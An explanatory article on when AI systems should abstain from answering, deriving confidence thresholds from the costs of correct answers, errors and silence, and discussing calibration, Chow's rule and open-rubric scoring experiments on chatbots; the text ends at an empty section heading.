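# Whether an AI system needs arbitrary confidence thresholds and domain classification to decide when to abstain

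## The argument that abstention rests on arbitrary choices

In machine learning, abstention means declining to answer a question, such as by saying "I don't know". Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, trace one branch of the idea to work that Chow published in 1970. They list medical diagnosis, credit scoring and the screening of job candidates among the fields where abstaining can be better than risking a wrong output. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made abstention more important because they reply fluently to almost anything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" The initials are used by the Production Guild of Great Britain, but each chatbot invented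 a different answer, one of them "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

People face the same choice daily. Suppose a visitor asks a resident of a small town when the last bus leaves. The resident thinks it goes at 11.40 but isn't sure. She can say "11.40", or say she doesn't know and point to the timetable across the square. A wrong answer may strand the visitor for the night, whereas if she says she doesn't know, he only has to walk across the square. She will answer if she is nearly certain and probably won't if she is half guessing, so her threshold is somewhere in between. The dispute is over how confident a machine should be before it answers, and whether there is any good reason to choose one threshold over another.

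### Ten questions and a threshold

A system's *confidence* is its estimate of the probability p that its answer is correct. The *threshold*, t, is the confidence above which the system answers and below which it abstains. The invented example below lists ten questions, a system's confidence in its best answer to each, and whether that answer is correct.

| Question | Confidence | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
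| What is the capital of Portugal? | 0.98 | correct |
| How many minutes are there in a day? | 0.95 | correct |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | 0.91 | correct |
| When did the town's old bridge open? | 0.85 | wrong |
| Which melts first, tin or lead? | 0.80 | correct |
| When does the last bus leave? | 0.72 | correct |
| How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? | 0.65 | correct |
| Is ibuprofen safe with this blood-pressure tablet? | 0.55 | wrong |
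| Who played the innkeeper in an old film? | 0.40 | correct |
| When is a certain private person's birthday? | 0.25 | wrong |

*Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the questions it answers. Both depend on t:

| Threshold t | Answered | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
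| 0.6 | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |

Ruggieri and Pugnana use a selection function g(x), which equals 1 when the confidence for question x exceeds the threshold t and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the average of g. Selective risk is the average of error times g, divided by coverage. At t = 0.6, selective risk is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%.

At t = 0.9 the system makes no mistakes, but it withholds four correct answers. The risk rises between 0.6 and 0.75, because the system drops two correct answers (the bus and the rice) and still gives its confident wrong answer about the bridge. Over many questions, though, a higher threshold normally means that a smaller share of the answers given are wrong, provided that confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A designer can adjust this trade-off at any time because changing the threshold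 requires no retraining, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out for a system that checks scientific claims.

All of this assumes that the confidence figures are *calibrated*, meaning that stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers. Of all the answers with confidence 0.8, for example, about 80% should be right. The invented system's average confidence of 0.71 is close to its accuracy of seven correct answers out of ten, but ten questions are too few to test calibration. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used 1,000 separate questions to calibrate each model. They grouped answers by confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and rescaled the model's raw scores to minimize the weighted average gap. Without a step like this, a system set to answer when its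 confidence is above 0.75 may in practice answer whenever its chance of being right is above 0.5.

Even perfect calibration, though, would not pick out a row of the second table.

### The argument in five steps

The argument below is a reconstruction. Researchers and engineers have stated several of its premises separately, mostly while recommending abstention, and would presumably resist its conclusion.

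1. Confidence comes in degrees, but a system either answers or doesn't. A rule that leads from confidence to behaviour therefore needs a cut-off.
2. The right cut-off differs between contexts.
3. The system must therefore recognise which context it is in.
4. Neither the cut-off nor the border between contexts has a uniquely correct place.
5. So no principled rule exists for when to abstain.

Engineering practice is mostly consistent with premise 1. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the usual method as learning a confidence function and then setting a threshold on it. But the claim that a system either answers or doesn't is too simple. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, scores refusal from 0 (a full answer) to 1 (a full refusal), with partial answers in between. It reports that some systems use thresholds to force partial answers into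 one category or the other. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint of the article by Kalai and colleagues, acknowledges that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy", and mentions hedging, omitting details and asking questions as other ways to signal uncertainty.

Hedging is of limited help because it adds a second cut-off. The resident who says "11.40, I think, but do check" needs one cut-off between the plain answer and the hedge, and another between the hedge and silence. If she reported her confidence instead, she would need no cut-off, but the visitor would have to decide whether 72% is high enough to skip the timetable.

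Premise 1 also covers only what a rule would need, not how existing models behave. Kumaran and colleagues gave language models 1,000 factual questions with four options and a fifth option to abstain. The instructions asked for caution but gave no numerical threshold. The models' choices still fitted an *implied threshold*, which is one that nobody wrote down but that follows from a system's behaviour or rewards. Here it was the confidence at which a model was as likely to abstain as to answer. Smaller open models seem less consistent. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that adding one line, which restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain", raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 0.75. With that line included, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point, so a model can abstain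 often without following the threshold in its instructions.

Premise 2 is the best supported. Kalai and colleagues call the usefulness of a response "context specific and subjective", and note that inventing an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. With t = 0.5 for all ten questions, the system gives its wrong answer about ibuprofen and withholds its correct guess about the film, where a mistake would have hurt nobody. Separate thresholds, say 0.9 for health and 0.3 for trivia, would handle both questions better.

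Using two thresholds requires some way to tell health questions from trivia. A class of questions with its own threshold is a *domain*, and a *domain classifier* assigns questions to domains. *The Selective Abstention Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026), a blog post, recommends a similar component, a lightweight classifier that routes types of query to different thresholds. However, its types include questions with false premises, requests for live information and questions about private data, which differ mainly in why an answer would fail and much less in how serious the failure would be. The post therefore supports sorting in general more than the sorting by stakes that premise 2 requires.

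There is also a gap between premises 2 and 3, because the context can come from outside the system. Kalai and colleagues propose the *open rubric*, a test instruction that states how the grader scores errors and abstentions. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses 3, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 0.75, and the model does not have to recognise the context itself. This works well in an exam, but visitors asking about buses do not usually specify how to score errors and abstentions.

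The conclusion depends most on premise 4, which has the least direct support in the sources. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that explicit thresholds allow objective grading even if they are "somewhat arbitrary or even random", but that remark concerns tests, where any stated threshold is fair to a model that can read it. For real use, the paper says the ideal penalty might reflect likely harm, but calls this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. An ideal penalty may still exist even if it is hard to find. The argument that the border between contexts is arbitrary needs no source, because the rice question supports it. The system answers the question if it is classified as cookery, with a threshold of 0.3, but abstains if it is classified as health, with a threshold of 0.9. There are reasons for both classifications, since rice can cause food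 poisoning but most people who ask are just wondering about leftovers.

### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

Much of the argument's force comes from running together four complaints that one might make about a rule.

In the most serious sense of "arbitrary", a choice is arbitrary if nobody has any reason for it, as when a designer picks the threshold t at random. The conclusion that no principled rule exists depends on this sense.

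A different complaint is that the threshold depends on values. One hospital may set t at 0.9 and another at 0.95 because the second is more worried about wrong advice. Each can give a reason for its choice, even if the other doesn't share it. Premise 2, on the variety of contexts, supports only this kind of arbitrariness.

A rule can also be imprecise, meaning that the reasons for it support a range but not an exact point within it. In an extreme case from Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, specifies only that a correct answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. Let L be the error penalty, the points lost for a wrong answer when a correct one earns 1 and abstention earns 0. The ranking then implies only that L is greater than zero. Every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 is the best one for some such L, so the ranking rules out only 0 and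 1 themselves. A designer who knows more about the users might have reasons to narrow the range to 0.7–0.8, but then choose 0.75 only because it is a round number. The first half of premise 4, that the cut-off has no uniquely correct place, relies on imprecision.

Another objection is that the switch from answering to abstaining is abrupt. With t = 0.75, the system answers at a confidence of 0.76 and abstains at 0.74, although the two cases hardly differ. The objection applies to the cut-off in premise 1 and to the border between domains in premise 4, where a small change of wording could move the rice question from one threshold to the other. Premise 3 involves no arbitrariness itself, but the objection to the border between domains depends on it. A designer could make the switch gradual by having the probability of abstaining fall smoothly as confidence rises, as in the model by Kumaran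 and colleagues. Near the threshold, chance would then determine who gets an answer, which some people may not consider an improvement.

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, they do not show that every threshold is as good as every other, which the conclusion as worded requires. They show only that abstention rules are like a town speed limit of 50 km/h, which is value-dependent, imprecise and abrupt. The limit reflects how a council weighs injuries against travel time, 48 would have done as well, and a driver at 50 is treated differently from a driver at 51. The council still has reasons to choose 50 rather than 5 or 200.

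### Abstention and suspended judgement

The argument assumes that a system first finds an answer and then checks whether it is confident enough to give it. In *Abstaining machine learning*, Schuster (2025) asks how closely such a system resembles a person who suspends judgement, which philosophers regard as a neutral stance distinct from belief and disbelief.

Schuster finds that threshold systems do not abstain in the way people suspend judgement. A person who suspends judgement on whether a tumour is malignant takes a stance on that question. A threshold system deals with two questions. A predictor first outputs "benign", as it would if the system could not abstain, and a separate component then checks whether this output is certain enough. Schuster calls this *attached* abstention. The abstention is a response only to the question about certainty, since the predictor has already classified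 the tumour.

Schuster accepts the comparison for *merged* abstention, where the system learns to abstain in the same training that teaches it to answer. Developers can label some training examples "abstention", but abstaining is then the correct label for those examples and so, in effect, one more answer. They can instead keep the labels and change the penalties to 1 for a wrong output, 0 for a correct one and something in between, say 0.2, for abstaining. The system then learns to abstain where the data are unclear. She likens this to a person who thinks the question has an answer but cannot tell from the evidence what it is.

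The penalty of 0.2 is relevant to premise 1. By Chow's rule, which Schuster cites in a footnote, such a system should abstain when the probability of its most likely output is below 0.8, which is 1 minus the penalty. So the merged system also has a threshold, which someone set by choosing the penalty.

Merging does provide a better explanation of individual cases. Schuster describes an experiment in which Thulasidasan and colleagues added a smudge to a tenth of the training images and gave those images random labels. The classifier learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map of what had driven its output highlighted the smudge. An attached system can report little more than that its certainty fell below the threshold. But while the smudge explains why the classifier abstained on a particular image, it doesn't justify setting the penalty at 0.2.

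Withholding an assertion may also be a closer human counterpart to attached abstention than suspending judgement is. The resident who thinks "11.40" and keeps it to herself has a best guess but considers it too weak to pass on. People do this all the time, and a rule for when to speak only needs to cover this kind of withholding.

Schuster confines her analysis to classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of outputs, and language models do not fit her two types neatly. A model that has learned to write "I don't know" produces those words by the same process as any others, so its abstention looks merged. Yet Kumaran and colleagues describe a two-stage decision in which the model forms a confidence signal and a policy then compares that signal with a threshold. When they artificially strengthened the signal inside one model, Gemma 3 27B, it abstained less, and when they weakened the signal,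 it abstained more. They make no claim about how the network carries out either stage. If their description is right, a language model can contain something like an attached threshold even though no engineer added one.

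## How the costs of answering and abstaining fix a threshold

The resident in the square could calculate whether to answer if she knew how much each outcome would cost the visitor. Suppose he loses nothing if her answer is correct, but a wrong answer makes him miss the bus and pay £60 for a room. He would pay £2 to avoid walking to the timetable. She is 72% sure that the answer is 11.40, so if she says so, his expected loss is 28% of £60, or £16.80. If she says she doesn't know, he loses only £2, so she should send him to the timetable. If the timetable were on the far side of town and he would pay £20 to avoid the walk, she should say "11.40", because £16.80 is less than £20. Her confidence and the price of the room are the same in both cases.

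### The general rule

A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Let u_c be the utility of a correct answer, u_a that of abstaining and u_w that of a wrong answer. A system that answers with confidence p can expect p·u_c + (1 − p)·u_w, and one that abstains gets u_a. Answering is therefore better when

p·u_c + (1 − p)·u_w > u_a.

Collecting the terms in p gives p·(u_c − u_w) > u_a − u_w. A correct answer is better than a wrong one, so u_c − u_w is positive, and dividing by it gives

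p > (u_a − u_w) / (u_c − u_w).

The right-hand side is the threshold t. Its numerator is the difference in value between abstaining and answering wrongly, and its denominator is the difference in value between answering correctly and answering wrongly. For the visitor, t is (−2 + 60) / (0 + 60), or about 0.97, when the timetable is across the square, and (−20 + 60) / 60, or about 0.67, when it is across town. The resident's 0.72 lies between the two.

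Premise 1 of the argument is that a rule for abstaining needs a cut-off. Here the cut-off follows from comparing the utilities of answering and abstaining, so nobody has to add it separately. The expected utility of answering rises linearly with p and the utility of abstaining stays constant, so the two are equal at only one value of p, which is the cut-off.

Adding the same amount to all three utilities, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, doesn't change t. A designer therefore needs only the ratio of how much worse an error is than abstaining to how much better a correct answer is than abstaining. If abstaining is worse than an error, t is negative and the system should always answer, and if abstaining is at least as good as a correct answer, the system should never answer.

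When the exam is scored 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error, the formula becomes t = L / (1 + L). The table applies it to the ten invented questions from the previous section.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Questions answered | Points | Points if it answers all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 | −2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 | −20 |
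| 19 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | −50 |

The formula maximises expected points, so a different threshold can still score higher on a particular set of ten questions. At L = 3, a threshold of 0.6 would have earned 3 points instead of 1, because the answers about the bus and the rice happened to be right. But an answer given at a confidence of 0.72 earns 0.72 − 0.28 × 3 = −0.12 points on average, so a system that keeps giving such answers will lose points over time.

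The thresholds also get closer together as the penalty for an error rises. Two designers who disagree about whether to deduct 9 points or 19 for an error would set thresholds only five percentage points apart.

### Chow's rule

Engineers reached this rule long before chatbots, while building machines that read characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions and looked for the system with the best expected result. ("Rejection" is the older engineering word for abstention.) The rule that now carries Chow's name usually goes back to a paper of 1970. It works with costs instead of utilities: w_c for a correct classification, w_r for a rejection and w_e for an error. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the ratio on which the threshold depends as (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c). This ratio is the largest probability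 of error that is worth risking. The system rejects an input when its most probable answer falls short of the remainder:

reject when max P(answer | input) < 1 − (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c).

The right-hand side simplifies to (w_e − w_r) / (w_e − w_c). A cost is a utility with its sign reversed, so substituting w_e = −u_w, w_r = −u_a and w_c = −u_c gives (u_a − u_w) / (u_c − u_w), the threshold derived above.

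Later work mostly sets the cost of a correct answer to 0, of an error to 1, and of abstaining to c. The threshold is then 1 − c, so a c of 0.2 gives the 0.8 in Schuster's example. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, also use 0.2 and note that a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96. Because the decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold, they train classifiers that never estimate the probability. In exam scoring with an error penalty of L, c equals 1 / (1 + L), so a c of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of 4.

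They also assume that c is below 0.5, as most of the studies they build on do, which rules out thresholds of 0.5 or lower. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, likewise start their thresholds at one half. With only two classes to choose between, the likelier one always has a probability of at least one half, so a lower threshold would never have made their system abstain. Questions put to a chatbot can have thousands of possible answers, so the likeliest one can have a probability below one half. The invented system had a confidence of only 0.40 in its guess about the film, but in a pub quiz that deducts nothing for errors, it should still answer.

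Chow's 1970 paper also described how errors and rejections trade off against each other. On a plot of error rate against rejection rate, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the probability of error at the cut-off, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts. At t = 0.75, for instance, a question at the cut-off has a 25% chance of a wrong answer. Abstaining on four more such questions avoids one error on average and gives up three correct answers. At L = 3, the gain and the loss are both 3 points. A designer who picks 0.75 because the curve looks good there has accepted this trade-off, whether or not they thought about costs.

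All this holds only if the probabilities are right. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that when the estimates are off, a separate threshold for each class of answer can beat Chow's single one. If the system is overconfident when it predicts "potatoes", a higher threshold for potatoes makes up for it. They tested this with two classifiers that sorted 10,944 pixels from images of farmland near Feltwell, England, into sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. The separate thresholds gave higher accuracy across rejection rates of up to 20%. However, they chose all the thresholds on the same test pixels they used for the comparison, which favours a method with five adjustable thresholds over one with a single threshold.

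Unlike the separate thresholds for health and trivia in the previous section, their thresholds have nothing to do with stakes. Mistaking carrots for potatoes counts the same as the reverse. The extra thresholds compensate for faulty probabilities, and better calibration within each class would reduce the need for them.

### Costs that change with the question

The utilities in the formula can change from one question to the next. Cheng, Cao and colleagues write the cost of rejecting as c(x), a function of the input x, in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Under Chow's rule, the system should then abstain when its highest probability is at most 1 − c(x).

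The notation sets the cost of an error to 1 for every question, so c(x) is the cost of abstaining relative to the cost of an error. A question on which errors do little harm therefore has a high c(x). If c(x) is 0.1 for the ibuprofen question and 0.7 for the film question, the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.3, the same values used earlier for health and trivia.

Giving each question its own cost, c(x), helps with the rice question, which the system answered under cookery but abstained on under health. With a c(x) of 0.4, the question has a threshold of 0.6, so the system answers at its confidence of 0.65 without anyone having to classify the question. A domain is one coarse way to supply c(x), since every question in it gets the same cost. On this view, Premise 3, that the system must recognise its context, is too narrow. The system needs an estimate of the costs, which it can get by sorting questions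 into contexts or in other ways. But an estimate of harm can be wrong too, and some component or person still has to produce it.

### When silence does harm

Exam scoring gives abstention a zero, but abstaining can also carry a penalty, which lowers the threshold. With L = 19 and a score of zero for abstaining, t is 0.95. If abstaining instead loses 9 points and the other scores stay the same, t falls to (−9 + 19) / (1 + 19) = 0.5.

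Suppose a walker on a moor at dusk asks the assistant on her phone which of two paths leads down to the road. The right path is worth 1 point to her, and the wrong one, which means a night in the open, is worth −19. If the assistant says it doesn't know, she will guess, with an even chance of being right, so the expected value of abstaining is half of 1 plus half of −19, or −9. Answering is better than this at any confidence above 0.5, so the assistant should tell her which path it thinks is right, and preferably how sure it is.

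The result doesn't depend on the figure of 19. Suppose that silence leaves a person to choose alone, with a probability q of choosing correctly and the same consequences as before. Then u_a = q·u_c + (1 − q)·u_w. Putting this into the formula gives

t = q·(u_c − u_w) / (u_c − u_w) = q.

The stakes cancel out of the comparison, so the system should answer when it is more likely to be right than the person would be without it, whether the wrong path loses 19 points or 1,900.

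High stakes raise the threshold when abstaining is much safer than giving a wrong answer. Someone who gets no answer about ibuprofen can skip the tablet and put up with the headache. If the headache scores −1 and a wrong answer again scores −19, the threshold is (−1 + 19) / 20, or 0.9. The threshold in the earlier case was only 0.5, even though the worst outcome had the same score, so a high-stakes question doesn't always need a high threshold.

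In the exam table, the error penalty must be measured relative to silence. In the moor example, a correct answer is 10 points better than silence and a wrong one is 10 points worse, so the case belongs in the row for L = 1, even though a wrong answer is a disaster. A designer who looked only at how bad the error was would have used the row for L = 19, and the assistant would have left the walker to guess.

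u_a is the hardest of the three utilities to estimate because it depends on what the person does next. The ibuprofen threshold would drop if the person intended to take the tablet unless warned, and rise if a pharmacist were standing beside them.

### When some wrong answers are worse than others

The resident's £60 was a simplification because it gave every wrong answer the same utility, when a wrong time can be too late or too early. Suppose she believes that the last bus leaves at 11.40 with probability 0.72 and at 11.20 with probability 0.28. If she says "11.40" and it leaves at 11.20, the visitor pays for a room. If she says "11.20" and it leaves at 11.40, he waits twenty minutes, which he would pay £1 to avoid. His expected loss is £16.80 if she says "11.40", £2 if she says nothing and £0.72 if she says "11.20". The best time to give him is therefore 11.20, even though she thinks it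 is probably wrong, and ideally she would say "be there by 11.20". A threshold on her confidence in her best guess could not have produced that advice, because it only decides whether she says "11.40" or nothing.

When some errors cost more than others, each answer can also require its own threshold. Suppose a system classifies tumours as benign or malignant. Calling a malignant tumour benign costs 20, calling a benign one malignant costs 2, and referring the case to a specialist costs 1. Let m be the probability that the tumour is malignant.

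- Saying "benign" has an expected cost of 20m, which is below 1 only if m is below 0.05. The system needs a confidence above 0.95.
- Saying "malignant" has an expected cost of 2(1 − m), which is below 1 only if m is above 0.5. The system needs a confidence above 0.5.

At a confidence of 0.8, the system should therefore answer "malignant" but not "benign". If it could not refer cases, it would have to choose the answer with the lower expected cost. Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that when a false alarm costs α and a miss costs 1 − α, this means predicting the positive class if its probability exceeds α. With a cost of 2 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss, α is 2/22, or about 0.09. A system that cannot abstain should therefore call a tumour malignant even when it assigns a 90% probability to the tumour being benign.

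The general method is to compare the expected utility of the best answer with the utility of abstaining. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, formulate it using a loss for each pair of prediction and truth. The system finds the prediction with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. There is still a single threshold, applied to expected loss rather than confidence. In the tumour example, this threshold is 1 for both answers, and the two confidence thresholds follow from it.

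The change matters most for predictions that are hard to label "correct" or "wrong", such as numerical ones. Cheng and colleagues score these by squared error and prove that the best system predicts the average of the possible values and abstains when their variance exceeds c(x). If the possible departure times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, their variance is 100 squared minutes, and the system should abstain whenever c(x) is below that.

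The general method is hard for a chatbot to apply because it requires more than a single confidence figure, which doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided between harmless and dangerous mistakes. For example, a system that is 90% sure a mushroom is edible also needs to estimate how much of the other 10% belongs to bland species and how much to poisonous ones.

### Targets instead of costs

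A cost in squared minutes is hard to judge, and this is a mild case of a common problem. Franc and colleagues point out that the cost of rejecting is difficult to state when it comes in different physical units from the cost of an error, as when a specialist's hours have to be weighed against a patient's health. Two other formulations avoid stating it. In the first, which they credit to Pietraszek in 2005, the designer sets a maximum selective risk and the system answers as many questions as it can within that limit. In the second, the designer sets a minimum coverage and the system keeps selective risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues knew of no earlier formal definition of the second version, though Highleyman (1962) had already related costs to the similar problem of minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. That problem is equivalent to minimising the loss when all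 errors have one cost and all rejections have a smaller one.

Franc and colleagues proved that these two formulations and the one with explicit costs all lead to the same form of rule. The system finds the prediction with the lowest expected loss. It gives that prediction as its answer if the loss is below a cut-off, abstains if the loss is above it, and may have to choose between the two at random if the loss equals the cut-off. The formulations differ only in how they set the cut-off and the probability of answering at a tie.

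Suppose the confidence figures for the ten questions are true probabilities and the maximum selective risk is 10%. The four most confident answers have error probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.15, which average 7.75%, so the system can give all four. The fifth, about tin and lead, has an error probability of 0.20 and would raise the average to 10.2%, just over the limit. The optimal rule gives the fifth answer with probability 0.9. The expected number of errors is then 0.31 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.49 in an expected 4.9 answers, which is exactly 10%. Without randomising, the system would have to stop at four answers, and its coverage would be 40% instead of 49%.

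Ties matter less when the costs are explicit, because both choices are then optimal and the system never needs to choose at random. At L = 19, for example, the system's confidence on the question about the minutes in a day equals the threshold of 0.95, and answering has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0 points, the same as abstaining. If confidence varies continuously, exact ties practically never occur, and no formulation needs random choice.

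The 10% limit on selective risk applies to the average across all the answers the system gives, so the system can still answer when it is less than 90% sure. In this example, its least certain answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. The cut-off is therefore at a confidence of 0.80, the same cut-off that an error penalty of 4 would give, although the designer never specified a penalty.

That hidden penalty depends on which other questions people ask, even if nothing about ibuprofen changes. If people also ask ten sums that the system cannot get wrong, the 10% limit allows much riskier answers. The cut-off falls to 0.40, which corresponds to an error penalty of about 0.67, so the system will now answer the ibuprofen question at a confidence of 0.55. If the three easiest of the original questions are removed instead, the system can't answer any, because even its best remaining answer has a 15%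 chance of being wrong.

Explicit costs avoid this defect because the expected cost is minimised separately for each input, so easy questions elsewhere cannot offset a risky answer. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, notes that Chow's rule follows almost immediately from this minimisation. A limit on average risk makes sense for someone who has promised a customer a certain error rate, but it is a poor substitute for costs when the aim is to protect the person asking about ibuprofen.

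Cheng and colleagues also argue that costs are often easier to state than a rejection rate, while Franc and colleagues describe the opposite difficulty. Both can be right in different settings. A firm that pays £5 for each human review knows its cost of abstaining but may not know what share of cases it should review. A clinic with two specialists knows how many cases they can see but would struggle to put a cost on a missed tumour.

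The three utilities fix exactly one correct threshold, contrary to the first half of premise 4, which said that the cut-off has no uniquely correct place. A designer who accepts scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for an error should set the threshold at 0.75. Setting it at 0.6 is a mistake, although a slightly misplaced threshold lowers the expected score only a little. The threshold can be arbitrary only if the scores are, which would mean that nobody can say why an error should lose 3 points instead of 9, or who should decide.

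## Who decides what a wrong answer costs

Anyone who writes a test for a language model sets a penalty for errors, even if that penalty is zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint from September 2025, proposes stating a confidence threshold t in every test question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, instead of trying to match the penalty to real harm. It suggests thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9, but the second penalty should be 3, because 0.75/0.25 is 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

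They argued that even an arbitrary threshold would do as long as the question states it, and that without a stated threshold developers would struggle to agree on the correct one, just as students would complain about an exam with an unspecified penalty. Some national exams, including JEE, NEET and GATE in India, deduct points for errors and tell candidates so in advance. An exam board may also set its penalty for a reason unrelated to harm. If every question has five options, deducting a quarter of a point for an error makes blind guesses earn nothing on average.

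### Stated and unstated thresholds

The preprint also claims that a single model may be best at every threshold if the instructions state the threshold, but that no model can be best at every unstated threshold unless it is always correct. The ten invented questions show why. The table gives the expected points for different policies, assuming the system's confidence figures are true probabilities.

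| Questions the system answers | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7.06 | 4.12 | −1.76 | −19.40 |
| The eight above 0.5 | 6.41 | 4.82 | 1.64 | −7.90 |
| The five above 0.75 | 4.49 | 3.98 | 2.96 | −0.10 |
| The three above 0.9 | 2.84 | 2.68 | 2.36 | 1.40 |
| Those above the stated threshold | 7.06 | 4.82 | 2.96 | 1.40 |

Each of the first four policies is the best of the four in only one column. A system that doesn't know the penalty has to pick one of them and keep it for all four columns. If the question states the penalty, the system can change its policy from column to column, which produces the results in the last row. A random threshold then does no harm and may even improve the test, since a model cannot do well by learning one fixed level of caution.

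Stating the threshold doesn't guarantee that the same model will score highest at every value of L. One model might score highest at L = 0 because it has learned more trivia, while another scores highest at L = 9 because it has learned fewer facts but with higher confidence.

In the journal article of April 2026, Kalai and colleagues put more weight on how much the context affects the seriousness of an error. A test score should approximate the utility of a response, but nobody can determine that utility from the question alone. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) record an example in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. A wrong birthday usually does no harm, but it could do a lot in a hospital that uses birthdays to check which treatment a patient should get. The question might be worded the same way in both cases.

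An open rubric avoids this difficulty by stating the scoring in the question. The article offers two equivalent versions. In the first, an error loses L points and abstaining earns 0. In the second, an error earns 0 and abstaining earns t, so a model gets 75% of full credit for saying "I don't know" when t = 0.75. Subtracting t from each score in the second version and dividing by 1 − t gives the first. Kalai and colleagues preferred the second for their experiment because they found it easier to understand.

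### An experiment with open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues' experiment tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set, with each reply graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues consider it ideal for a model not to answer when it isn't confident. Many developers nevertheless report only the share of correct answers.

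The four models were Gemini 3 Pro from Google, GPT-5 from OpenAI, Grok 4 from xAI and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic. In the baseline condition, each model answered the question. In the other condition, it produced two independent answers and then judged whether they agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise it abstained. The researchers ran both conditions without a rubric and then with rubrics for t = 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to L = 0, 1, 3 and 9. Abstaining makes no sense at t = 0, so the model chose the better of its two answers instead.

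The table shows average scores per question, first for the baseline and then with the consistency check.

| Model | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
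| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, the check raised every score, including those at L = 3 and L = 9. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy also rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told only that errors carried no penalty in the rubric, so its lower accuracy without a rubric was partly due to caution.

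At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models had negative baseline scores even though the question stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by abstaining on all 4,326 questions. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one, as Kalai and colleagues report, but they didn't abstain enough. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, but a model with sound confidence estimates would produce the same scores if it applied the wrong threshold to them.

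High penalties also magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, which documents a software version of the test, lists "noisy and incorrect labels" among SimpleQA's limitations. If the key were wrong for a tenth of the questions, a model that always answered correctly would score 0 at L = 9. It would still score 0.6 at L = 3, so that many errors could not alone explain the negative scores there.

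There is also some doubt about which OpenAI model was tested. The article lists GPT-5, but a copy of the instructions for the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 and gives the same total cost of $2,778.56. All four companies have released newer models since the researchers ran their queries in February 2026, so the scores may not reflect how current models behave.

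### When nobody states the cost

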